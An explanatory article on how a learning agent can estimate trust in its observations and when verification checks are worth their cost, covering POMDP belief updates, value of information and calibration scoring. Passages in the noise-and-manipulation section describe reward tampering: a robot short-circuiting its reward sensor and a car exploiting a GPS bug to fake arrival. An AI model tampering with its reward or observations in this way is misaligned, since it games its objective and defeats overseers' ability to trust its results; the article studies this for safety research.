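# How a learning agent can estimate whether to trust its observations and when to pay for a check

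## The problem of acting on observations that may be false

Reinforcement learning is a method of machine learning in which a program called the agent acts, receives numerical scores and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. Much of the basic theory assumes that the agent's observations are true. This assumption does not hold for a robot with a worn sensor or a software agent that reads records others can edit. Such an agent needs to estimate whether its current information is correct and decide when to pay for better information before it acts.

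### State, observation and belief

An inspection robot in a chemical plant can serve as an example. Google DeepMind (2026) describes how Spot, a walking robot from Boston Dynamics, visits thermometers, pressure gauges and sight glasses in industrial facilities, where a model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 can read the instruments. The plant's *state* at each step includes the actual pressure behind a valve, the robot's position, and whatever else affects what happens next. The robot takes an *action*, the state changes, and the robot receives a *reward*, a number that is negative when something has gone wrong. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action from the information it has. Learning means changing the policy to maximize the expected total reward.

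The textbook model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. An MDP allows plenty of uncertainty about an action's effects but none about the agent's current state, as Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) stress in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*.

A real robot has only an *observation*, such as a camera image of a dial. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) gives two reasons why an observation may not reveal the state. A sensor covers only part of the world, so several states can produce the same reading. Sensors are also noisy, so a single state can produce different readings. Spaan's example of noise is a face-recognition program that reports person A when person B is standing in front of the robot.

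A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP with this gap written in. It keeps the states, actions and rewards, along with the transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′. A single observation no longer settles the state, so the agent needs memory. Storing the whole history would work, but the history grows without limit. The usual substitute is a *belief state* b, which assigns a probability to every possible state and which the agent revises after each step by Bayes' rule:

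$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state. The factor O weights each state by how likely it makes the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the history that is relevant to the next decision.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares and a goal in the third. A move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes west. If a wall at either end blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. The squares without the goal all look alike. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10,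 0.16 and 0.74. The agent now has a fair idea of where it is, even though its two observations were identical.

Researchers now apply the same methods to language models. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trains language-model agents in simulated tasks where the simulator can compute, after every step, the exact belief that the evidence supports. The reward depends on that belief and not on luck, so in one example, answering "cup 4" scores about −7 whether or not the hidden object is there. The agents learned when to stop gathering evidence and answer, but they did not learn to choose more informative steps than the untrained model did.

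In the gauge example, the agent needs to know whether the valve is safe to open. Suppose the gauge is right 80% of the time, whether or not the valve is safe, and it reads "safe". If safe and unsafe were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the reading is correct is 0.80. If 95% of such valves are safe, the probability rises to (0.95 × 0.8) / (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2), or about 0.99. If only 5% are safe, it falls to about 0.17. How far an agent should trust a reading therefore depends on how likely each state was beforehand as well as on the sensor's error rate.

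### Noise, faults and manipulation

The arithmetic above treats errors as random noise, such as glare on the glass, a trembling needle or a bad camera frame. An agent can easily reduce the effect of such noise by looking again. Starting from even odds, three independent "safe" readings from the 80% gauge raise the probability of safety to about 0.985.

With a lasting fault, such as a needle stuck at yesterday's pressure, three readings give no more information than one, but an agent whose model assumes independent noise will still arrive at 0.985. Drift, where a sensor's error grows slowly over months, has the same effect and is harder to notice. A useful check must therefore use a different source, such as a second instrument on the same pipe.

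*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. The error occurs only there, and training rewards the robot for going back. In cases like this, the corrupted states are the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if errors occurred at random. An agent that searches hard for high scores will tend to find the states where the score is wrong, so an accidental fault can do as much damage as an attack.

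In deliberate manipulation, someone chooses the error. An intruder might feed the robot's camera a recording of the dial from a quiet day. The false reading then looks ordinary and arrives when it does the most harm, and the intruder may have tampered with the second gauge too. The agent can also manipulate its own observations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car with a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination. Once the car finds the bug, it stops driving. Research on tampering covers the incentives behind such behaviour.

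The cause of the errors matters for learning because an estimate fitted to past errors becomes less reliable the more future errors differ from them. Steady noise continues to produce similar errors. Drift gradually changes them, and an adversary has a motive to change them deliberately.

### The robot's choice

In the running example, the robot reads a gauge that indicates the valve is safe to open. It can open the valve, check the reading or use a fallback. A *verification action*, or *check*, has a cost and returns better evidence on whether the observation is correct, such as walking over to the second gauge. A *fallback* is a safe action that gives up some or all of the task reward, such as waiting, stopping or calling an operator. Checks and fallbacks together are *protective actions*. The costs below are invented for illustration and are in the units of the task reward.

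| Choice | Cost if the reading is correct | Cost if the reading is false |
|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 0 | L = 100 |
| Fall back | F = 10 | F = 10 |
| Check first | c = 1, plus the cost of what the robot does next | c = 1, plus the cost of what the robot does next |

One accident carries the same penalty as a hundred checks or ten fallbacks. A robot that checks every reading incurs a small penalty each time, while one that never checks will occasionally have an accident. The best choice for a given reading depends on how likely that reading is to be false.

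That likelihood is the agent's *doubt*, written q. The *trust estimate* is 1 − q, the agent's probability that its current observation is correct in the respects that matter for the next action. A gauge reading that is 2% too high therefore counts as correct if it is still on the right side of the safety limit.

If the robot had a complete and accurate POMDP of the plant, it could compute the trust estimate from its belief state. But usually nobody can specify in advance how the sensors will fail, so the robot has to learn the estimate from experience. The *trust head* is the part of its neural network that outputs the estimate, and it sits beside the part that selects actions.

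A trust estimate helps with such a decision only if it is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 90% of the observations the agent gives 90% trust are correct. Suppose the robot gives 99% trust to readings that are correct 90% of the time. It then estimates the expected loss from opening the valve as 1 instead of 10. The Brier score and the expected calibration error measure such mismatches.

### Other quantities called trust

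Several neighbouring lines of work use the words "trust" and "confidence" for something else, and their results do not transfer without care.

Most work on confidence in language models concerns the model's own answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RLCR, a training method by Damani and colleagues in which the model states a confidence between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. A wrong answer therefore receives −1 if the model stated full confidence and 0 if it stated zero confidence. The stated confidence applies to the model's output, not to the observation it relies on. The robot could be rightly confident that it had read the dial correctly even if the needle was stuck.

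Stated confidence is often a poor guide even to whether the model's own answers are right. In *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026), larger models such as GPT-OSS:20B were consistently overconfident, while Llama3:8B tended to underestimate its reliability or rated itself erratically. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with an external verifier's score, which is the fraction of checked claims that pass. On the same 958 items, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 0.139 for the models' own confidence and 0.093 for the verifier. The verifier's score is closer to a trust estimate because it uses evidence from outside the model, but it still measures the reliability of the model's claims, not of the observations it receives.

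Trust can also refer to the reward signal. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) introduces a "meta-trust" variable that depends on how stable the agent's prediction errors are and regulates how the agent learns. *Learning to Trust Experience* (2026) tests a related idea. In one of its experiments, when the agent enters a certain region of states, a random value replaces the true reward with probability 0.3. Low trust of this kind changes what the agent learns from an experience during training, whereas low trust in the gauge leads the robot to check the second instrument.

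In *Do You Trust the Process?* (2025), a reinforcement-learning agent that allocates services estimates how much each community member trusts the process. It starts from a uniform prior and updates its estimate whenever someone accepts or refuses a service.

The most closely related work, *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), infers trust from how much less costly checking an agent does once its partner has built up a good record, compared with the same model when it has no memory of that record. But an agent can skip a check either because the partner is reliable or because the check is expensive. The paper responds that an agent that only wanted to cut costs would check every partner less, whereas these agents cut back on partners with good records. That answers the objection for this experiment, but converting a rate of checking into a probability that the partner is reliable would still require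 knowing what the agent stood to lose and how much the check cost it.

### Where the question comes from

Operations research has long studied when an inspection is worthwhile. Spaan names machine maintenance and bridge inspection as the classic POMDP examples. Inspection requires stopping the machine or closing the bridge, and it still misses some flaws. A POMDP does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, and it values both by their expected reward.

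The gauge example takes its L and c from the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands before two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward door gains 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, the best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, which gives a belief of about 97%. If listening is only 65% reliable, the agent needs a lead of five, for a belief of about 96%, so it must listen far more to reach roughly the same certainty. In both versions the agent knows exactly how reliable its hearing is, whereas an agent with a trust head has to find that out.

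*Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that need no model of the world. With each action, the agent also decides whether to measure the next state, and the environment subtracts the cost of each measurement from the reward. If the agent doesn't measure, it gets the last measured state again, flagged as stale. On Cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, an agent facing a cost of 0.3 per measurement learned to measure at every other step and still kept the pole up for the full 200 steps. This set-up is easier than the plant because a measurement always reveals the true state and the agent always knows when its information is out of date, whereas a false gauge reading carries no flag.

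Safety research approached this problem by studying feedback that may be false. In a 2017 model by Everitt and colleagues, the agent observes its state correctly, but the reward passes through a corruption function that can differ from state to state. They tested Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, on a small grid with one goal tile worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. After a million steps, the agent's average observed reward was 0.92, while its average true reward was below 0.01. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) extended the model from rewards to any kind of feedback and introduced a simulator that stores feedback in the positions of blocks the agent can push.

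Everitt and colleagues also proved that no agent can do well in general without some assumption about the corruption. For every possible world, there is a mirror world in which the true rewards are reversed and the corruption is changed so that the agent observes the same thing in both. The agent's true rewards in the two worlds add up to the same total whatever policy it follows. So every policy's worst-case shortfall, measured against an agent that knew the truth, is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

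The proof concerns rewards, but the same reasoning applies to observations. Readings from one gauge, however many, cannot by themselves show whether it is accurate or consistently wrong. The paper's positive results assume a cap on the number of corrupt states and, in some cases, a set of states that the designers have secured, such as a laboratory. The robot has no secured states, so it has to get outside evidence from the second gauge, at a cost of 1 each time.

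## Deciding when a check is worth its price

Whether the inspection robot should walk to the second gauge depends on its doubt q, the cost L of acting on a false reading, the cost F of falling back and the cost c of the check.

### A check that is always right

Suppose the second gauge always shows whether the first reading is correct. Without checking, opening the valve has an expected loss of qL, and falling back has a loss of F. A robot that checks loses c, then opens the valve if the reading was correct and falls back if it was false. The reading is false with probability q, so checking has an expected loss of c + qF.

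Checking is cheaper than opening the valve when c + qF < qL, which means that q must exceed c/(L − F). It is cheaper than falling back when c + qF < F, which means that q must be below 1 − c/F. The robot should therefore check when

$$\frac{c}{L-F} \;<\; q \;<\; 1-\frac{c}{F}$$

With L = 100, F = 10 and c = 1, the limits are 1/90 (about 0.011) and 0.9. The robot should open the valve below the lower limit and fall back above the upper one. The table gives the expected costs for five readings. The middle three are the "safe" readings from the gauge that is right 80% of the time.

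| Reading | Doubt q | Open | Fall back | Check first | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% trust | 0.005 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.05 | Open |
| "Safe", where 95% of valves are safe | 0.013 | 1.3 | 10 | 1.13 | Check |
| "Safe", where half are safe | 0.20 | 20 | 10 | 3 | Check |
| "Safe", where 5% are safe | 0.83 | 83 | 10 | 9.3 | Check |
| 5% trust | 0.95 | 95 | 10 | 10.5 | Fall back |

A robot that is 98% sure of its reading should still walk to check it, because the penalty for an accident is a hundred times the penalty for the walk. At 95% doubt, the check is wasted because the robot will almost certainly have to fall back anyway, and the walk usually just adds 1 to the 10 it was already going to lose.

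A higher price narrows the range from both ends. At c = 5 the robot should check for doubts between 0.056 and 0.5, and at c = 8 only between 0.089 and 0.2. To see where the range closes, consider what the robot would do if it had no check. It would open the valve when qL is less than F, that is, when q is below F/L = 0.1, and fall back otherwise. At exactly 0.1 both choices cost 10. A free perfect check would cut that to qF = 1, a saving of 9. At lower doubt the saving is q(L − F), which shrinks as q falls. At higher doubt it is F(1 − q), which shrinks as q rises. The saving can therefore never exceed

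$$\frac{F(L-F)}{L} = \frac{10 \times 90}{100} = 9$$

Once the price reaches 9, a check isn't worth buying at any level of doubt. This limit rises with L but always stays below F, because a robot that can fall back for 10 has no reason to pay more than 10 to find out whether it needs to.

### The value of information

In decision theory, this saving is called the *value of information*. It is the expected result of the best decision made with the information minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. Ronald Howard set out the idea in a 1966 paper, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). He started from a limitation of Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures the information in a message by probabilities alone. By that measure, news that someone has lost all their savings carries no more information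 than equally improbable news about what they ate for supper. Howard argued that a decision maker also has to consider the consequences.

He imagined a clairvoyant who reveals the true value of an uncertain quantity. Before hearing the answer, the decision maker has to average over the possible answers using current probabilities, as the robot does when it calculates c + qF. No real experiment can be worth more than clairvoyance about the same quantity, so 9 is the most the robot should pay for any check of the gauge.

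Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, the company should bid 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost in advance would add only 1/96 to that profit, while knowing the lowest rival bid would add 27/96. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much, though its range is only twice as wide, because the company can then decide whether to win the contract. Knowing both quantities would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. Similarly, when an agent has several observations to check, the most uncertain one is not always the most valuable to check, and the agent cannot simply add up the values of separate checks.

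The value of information is an average, and in a single case information can do harm. In a 1967 follow-up paper, Howard worked out the distribution of gains and losses in the bidding example. Learning its own cost leaves the company's profit unchanged with probability 19/32 and reduces it with probability 7/32. For instance, if the company learns that its cost is low, it bids less than 5/4, and it earns less whenever a bid of 5/4 would also have won. Likewise, when the robot's doubt is 0.1, nine perfect checks in ten confirm the reading, and in those cases the robot would have done better to open the valve at once. A learner that judged checks one at a time would therefore conclude that most of them were a waste.

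The robot's saving is greatest at a doubt of 0.1, where it has no preference between opening the valve and falling back. At a doubt of 0.5, where the robot is least sure whether the reading is correct, a free perfect check saves only 5 because falling back is already much better than opening the valve. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* (Delquié, 2008) shows that, under quite general conditions, information is worth most to a decision maker who is indifferent between the options and loses value as the preference for one option grows. *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* (Bickel, 2008) cites narrower versions of this result from the 1980s.

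Doctors face the same three-way choice when they decide whether to withhold treatment, run a test or treat at once. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds and recommended testing only when the probability of disease falls between them. Treatment corresponds to the fallback, since it protects against the disease but has drawbacks of its own. The thresholds also account for the test's reliability and its risks to the patient.

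### A check that is sometimes wrong

The second gauge will sometimes be wrong too. Suppose that it gives the right verdict with probability r, where r is more than one half, whether the first reading is correct or false. It can then confirm a false reading or contradict a correct one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, analyse a check of this kind for software agents that act on stored records. The probability of a confirming result is

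$$\pi = (1-q)\,r + q\,(1-r)$$

The first term covers correct readings that the check rightly confirms, and the second covers false readings that it wrongly confirms. By Bayes' rule, the robot's doubt after each result becomes

$$q_{\text{confirm}} = \frac{q(1-r)}{\pi}, \qquad q_{\text{refute}} = \frac{qr}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose q = 0.1 and r = 0.9. Of a hundred readings, 90 are correct and 10 are false. The check confirms 81 of the correct readings and 1 of the false ones, and contradicts 9 of each. The doubt is therefore 1/82, or about 0.012, if the check confirms the reading, and 9/18, or 0.5, if it contradicts it. After a contradiction, the original reading is still as likely to be right as wrong, but the robot should fall back because opening the valve at even odds has an expected loss of 50.

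If the robot opens the valve after a confirming result and falls back after a refuting one, its expected cost is

$$c + q(1-r)L + (1-\pi)F = 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8$$

The second term is the cost of accidents that follow a wrong confirmation, and the third is the cost of all the fallbacks, half of which are unnecessary. Without a check, opening the valve or falling back would each cost 10. A perfect check would reduce the total to 2.

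Comparing this cost with qL and F, as before, gives the range of doubt in which an imperfect check pays:

$$\frac{c+(1-r)F}{rL-(2r-1)F} \;<\; q \;<\; \frac{rF-c}{(1-r)L+(2r-1)F}$$

When r = 1, this becomes the rule for a perfect check. The highest price worth paying is the earlier ceiling multiplied by 2r − 1, so a check that is right 90% of the time is worth at most 80% as much as a perfect one, and a check that is right half the time is worth nothing. The table uses the costs from the gauge example, with c = 1.

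| Reliability r of the check | Check when doubt is between | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.011 and 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.024 and 0.44 | 7.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.041 and 0.27 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.086 and 0.12 | 1.8 |

Errors in the check reduce the upper limit much more than they raise the lower one. In a plant where only 5% of valves are safe, a "safe" reading has a doubt of 0.83, and a perfect check was only just worth making. With a check that is 90% accurate, even a confirming result leaves a doubt of about 0.35, which is far too high for opening the valve. The robot would fall back after either result, so it should skip the check.

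The second gauge shows a pressure, and a pressure far below the safety limit is stronger evidence of safety than one just under it. The formula ignores this difference because it treats each reading as simply confirming or contradicting. Mungan finds in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the same simplification leads doctors to test too little. When a test gives a graded result, the best cut-off between "positive" and "negative" depends on how likely the disease was before the test, and a rule with fixed error rates can't adjust the cut-off to match. A doubtful robot could likewise require a very low second reading before opening the valve, so a check might still be worthwhile somewhat outside the limits in the table.

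### How the stakes change the decision

The calculations so far held the loss L at 100 and varied the doubt. Wang and colleagues instead hold the doubt fixed and vary the loss. In their example, an agent has a sixty-day-old record of a delivery address, and nothing contradicts it. The agent can use the address as it stands to send routine printed documents. Before sending something valuable, it should confirm the address, and if it cannot, it should decline to ship. The record is the same in both cases, so a score based only on its age, source and stated confidence cannot determine whether the agent should check it.

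Their theorem gives two thresholds for L when the doubt, the fallback cost, and the price and reliability of the check are held fixed. The agent should act when L is below the lower threshold, check when L is between the two, and fall back without checking when L is above the upper one. The middle range is empty if the check is too expensive, and the upper threshold is always finite if the check can be wrong.

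For q = 0.1, r = 0.9, c = 1 and F = 10, the expected loss is 2.8 + 0.01L if the agent checks, 0.1L if it opens the valve without checking, and 10 if it falls back without checking. Checking therefore has the lowest expected loss when L is between about 31 (2.8/0.09) and 720 (7.2/0.01).

The proof also gives outer limits on the cost of an accident, F/q_refute and F/q_confirm. Outside them, even a free check is useless because its result cannot change what the agent does. Here the limits are 20 and 820. If an accident costs less than 20, the robot should open the valve even after a refuting result, because a doubt of 0.5 then implies an expected loss below 10. If an accident costs more than 820, the robot should fall back even after a confirming result. Between 20 and 31, and between 720 and 820, the result can change the decision, but the expected saving is less than the check's price of 1.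 Language-model agents often buy checks that cannot help them. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) reports that models bought 108 unneeded tests in its benchmark, 61 of which had no expected benefit even before the fee.

When the stakes are highest, an agent should fall back without checking, because one in 82 confirmed readings is still false. With L = 1,000, opening the valve after a confirming result has an expected cost of about 12, which is more than the 10 for falling back. The robot would have to fall back whatever the second gauge showed, so checking first would only raise the cost from 10 to 11. An agent therefore needs to be able to decline an action without checking first. Otherwise, it would pay for checks that could not change its decision.

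A perfect check removes the upper threshold if its price is below (1 − q)F, which is 9 here. Once such a check confirms the reading, no risk is left, however bad an accident would be. The robot should therefore check at every L above 20, the point at which opening the valve and checking both cost 2.

Wang and colleagues also warn against valuing a check by how much it reduces the expected loss of the action the agent already plans to take. By that measure, no check is ever worth its price. With L = 100, opening the valve has an expected loss of 10 before the check. After the check, the expected loss is 1.22 with probability 0.82 and 50 with probability 0.18, which still averages 10. The check reduces the expected loss only because the robot switches to a different action in the 18% of cases where the result is refuting. Wang and colleagues credit this principle to Howard and do not claim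 the underlying mathematics as new. They apply it to agents whose actions rest on several stored claims, where one check may cover several claims and some claims have no check.

### Assumptions behind the rule

The rule assumes the losses are known. In a real plant, an engineer has to estimate the loss from an accident and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With a perfect check, such an error affects only the lower limit, which falls from 0.011 to 0.001 if L is really 1,000 rather than 100. With a 90% check, it also lowers the upper limit from 0.44 to 0.07. A robot with a doubt of 0.1 that wrongly believed L to be 100 would then check and open the valve if the result was confirming. Its expected loss would be 12.8, compared with 10 for falling back. Wang and colleagues note that a badly set loss shifts the boundary between acting and declining without any warning, and they recommend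 documenting and auditing losses set by hand.

Their own system also sets fixed limits on the expected loss and the probability of harm, which an action must meet regardless of the cost comparison. Such limits change the value of a check. If the robot could open the valve only when the probability of an accident was below 1%, one 90% check would be worth nothing at a doubt of 0.1, because even a confirming result would leave a doubt of 1.2%.

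The rule also assumes that an agent must fall back when a check shows its observation is false. But a check often provides the correct information too. An agent that finds an old address is wrong may learn the new one and still ship the parcel. If the correction removes the whole loss, a perfect check costs only c. Checking is then cheaper than acting without a check whenever q exceeds c/L, and cheaper than falling back whenever c is less than F. The upper limit on doubt disappears, so even an agent that is almost sure its record is wrong should check it.

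The rule also assumes that the robot makes one decision and can buy only one check. With L = 1,000 and a doubt of 0.1, a single 90% check was useless, but two can be worthwhile if there is a third gauge whose errors are independent of the other two. Two confirming results reduce the doubt to about 0.0014, and opening the valve then has an expected cost of only 1.4. If the robot falls back at the first refuting result, the whole plan costs about 5.5 on average, including the checks, compared with 10 for falling back at once. Wang and colleagues therefore look two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile. The rule also ignores any benefit to later decisions, so it undervalues a check whose result stays useful for several steps.

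All of these figures assume that the check's errors are independent of the observation's errors. If dirt in the pipe makes both gauges read low, the second gauge will tend to confirm the first gauge's false readings, and the doubt after a confirming result will be well above 1/82. A check that always made the same errors as the first gauge would leave the doubt at 0.1, whatever its stated reliability.

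The rule also assumes that the robot's doubt is accurate. The overconfident robot from the earlier example states a doubt of 0.01 when the true figure is 0.1. Because 0.01 is just below the lower limit of 0.011, the robot opens the valve without checking, although a perfect check would have cut its expected cost from 10 to 2.

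## Measuring whether the trust estimate is calibrated

An engineer can detect this kind of overconfidence by comparing the robot's trust estimates with the results of later checks. The comparison needs many readings, because an observation with 90% trust should still be false one time in ten. Each reading has a trust estimate p from the head (one minus the doubt q) and an outcome y, which is 1 if the reading was correct and 0 if it was false.

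### The Brier score and the expected calibration error

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the trust estimates and the outcomes. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For n readings,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A reading with 95% trust adds 0.0025 to the sum if it was correct and 0.9025 if it was false.

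The *expected calibration error* (ECE) compares groups of readings. The engineer sorts the readings into K groups with similar trust estimates. For group k, let w<sub>k</sub> be its share of all readings, p<sub>k</sub> its average trust estimate and f<sub>k</sub> the fraction of its readings that were correct. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,|p_k-f_k|$$

The table applies both formulas to 20 invented readings.

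| Trust p | Readings | Correct | Fraction correct | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.925 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.000 |

The squared differences add up to 2.725, so the Brier score is 2.725/20, or about 0.136. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.075.

A *reliability diagram* plots the fraction correct against the trust estimate, with one point per group. If the head is calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the points for 0.95 and 0.40 lie below it, so the head's trust estimates for those readings are too high.

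### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score reflects both how well calibrated the head is and how well it separates correct readings from false ones. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to pull these apart, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. In a group of readings that all have trust p, of which a fraction f are correct, the mean squared difference is

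$$f(1-p)^2+(1-f)p^2 = (p-f)^2 + f(1-f)$$

The term (p − f)² is the squared calibration gap. The term f(1 − f) is what would remain if the head had reported exactly f. Averaged over all groups, it equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the spread of the group frequencies around ȳ, the overall fraction correct. The Brier score is therefore

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

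Despite its name, the reliability term is an error, so a lower value is better. Higher resolution is better because it means the groups differ more in how often their readings are correct. The uncertainty term depends only on the plant.

In the table, 14 of the 20 readings are correct, so ȳ is 0.7 and uncertainty is 0.21. Reliability is 0.01125 and resolution is 0.085, so the Brier score is again 0.01125 − 0.085 + 0.21 ≈ 0.136. A head that gave every reading a trust of 0.7 would score 0.21. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as useful if its Brier score is below the uncertainty term, which requires resolution to be larger than reliability.

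The three terms add up exactly only if all the readings in a group have the same trust estimate. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that after half a century, statisticians still disagree about the exact form of the terms, and it proposes a version that always adds up.

### Why honest estimates minimise the Brier score

A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The algebra above shows that the Brier score is strictly proper. If a reading is correct with probability f, the expected score for reporting p is (p − f)² + f(1 − f), which is lowest only when p = f. For f = 0.9, the expected score is 0.090 for a report of 0.9, 0.098 for 0.99 and 0.100 for 1. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Brier remarked that forecasters could not "game" his score.

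The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Counting mistakes is proper but not strictly proper, because the count depends only on whether the reported probability is above or below one half, so a head that reports 0.51 for every reading makes the same number of mistakes as one that always reports 0.99.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each one exactly never gives the same number twice, so each report is grouped with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the gap between them is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 puts all the outcomes in one group, and the gap between 0.5 and their average shrinks towards zero as the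 sample grows. A forecaster who always reports slightly more than 0.5 is miscalibrated but still gets a lower ECE than the honest one.

Grouping nearby reports reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) finds that with n outcomes in m groups, an honest forecaster's measured error is of the order of √(m/n), compared with 1/√n for a constant forecast. With ten groups, sampling alone produces about three times as much error as it does for a constant forecast.

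*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that a forecaster making a sequence of predictions can also lower its measured calibration error by misreporting later forecasts. Suppose it reports 0.5 for each of a hundred coin flips and 52 come up 1. If it knows that the next four outcomes will all be 0, it can still report 0.5 for them. The group at 0.5 then has 52 ones out of 104, so its calibration gap is zero. Each of those four reports would add 0.25 to the summed Brier score, while an honest report of 0 would add nothing.

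Hartline and colleagues propose a calibration measure that a forecaster minimises by reporting true probabilities. It splits the reports into two groups at a random boundary, squares the total error in each group, adds the squares, and divides by the square of the number of reports. It then averages the result over all boundaries. Chance adds the same expected amount to the result whatever the reports are, so a forecaster gains nothing by making them coarser. The Brier score is a safer guide than ECE for choosing between trust heads, and ECE is better used to describe the chosen head.

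### Good scores from a useless estimate

Suppose 2% of a plant's readings are false and the head always reports 0.98. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.0196. Both numbers look excellent, but the head gives false readings the same estimate as true ones. Its resolution is therefore zero, and its Brier score equals the uncertainty term.

A second head might give 40 of every 1,000 readings a trust of 0.6 and the other 960 a trust of about 0.996. If 16 of the 40 and 4 of the 960 are false, this head is also calibrated, so its ECE is 0 too. Its Brier score is 0.0136, only 0.006 lower than the first head's.

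With the gauge costs (L = 100, F = 10 and c = 1) and a perfect check, the second head halves the average cost per reading to 0.6 and cuts the robot's walks from 1,000 to 40. A constant doubt of 0.02 is above the lower threshold of 0.011, so the robot checks every reading, at an average cost of 1.2. With the second head it checks only the 40 doubtful readings, at an average cost of 5, and opens the valve on the rest, at an average cost of 0.42.

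The Brier score also barely penalizes overconfidence when errors are rare. A head that always reported a trust of 1 would score 0.0200 instead of 0.0196, but the robot would then open every valve without checking, at an average cost of 2 instead of 1.2.

ECE depends on how the engineer groups the readings. Suppose half the readings have a trust of 0.91 and are correct 99% of the time, while the other half have a trust of 0.99 and are correct 91% of the time. The head gives the more accurate half the lower trust. With ten groups of equal width, all the readings fall into the top group, where the average trust and the fraction correct are both 0.95, so the ECE is 0. Putting each half in its own group would give an ECE of 0.08. The top group also covers every doubt up to 0.1, so the engineer cannot use this grouping to check calibration near a threshold of 0.011.

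Narrower groups contain fewer readings, so chance produces larger gaps between the stated trust and the fraction correct. If a perfectly calibrated head gives 90% trust to 50 readings, the expected gap is about 0.03. With five readings it is about 0.12. ECE adds up the absolute gaps, so these chance errors do not cancel. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) concludes that in many practical cases ECE cannot be estimated from data.

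### Rare errors, whole episodes and changing policies

A robot should open a valve without checking only if its doubt is below 0.011, and confirming a doubt that small takes a lot of data. If the true error rate were 0.03, a run of 100 readings would still contain no false ones about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate for a group of readings is below 0.011, the engineer needs about 270 readings from that group, all correct. The robot has no reason to check these readings, but it learns whether a reading is false only by checking. This problem matters even more in training.

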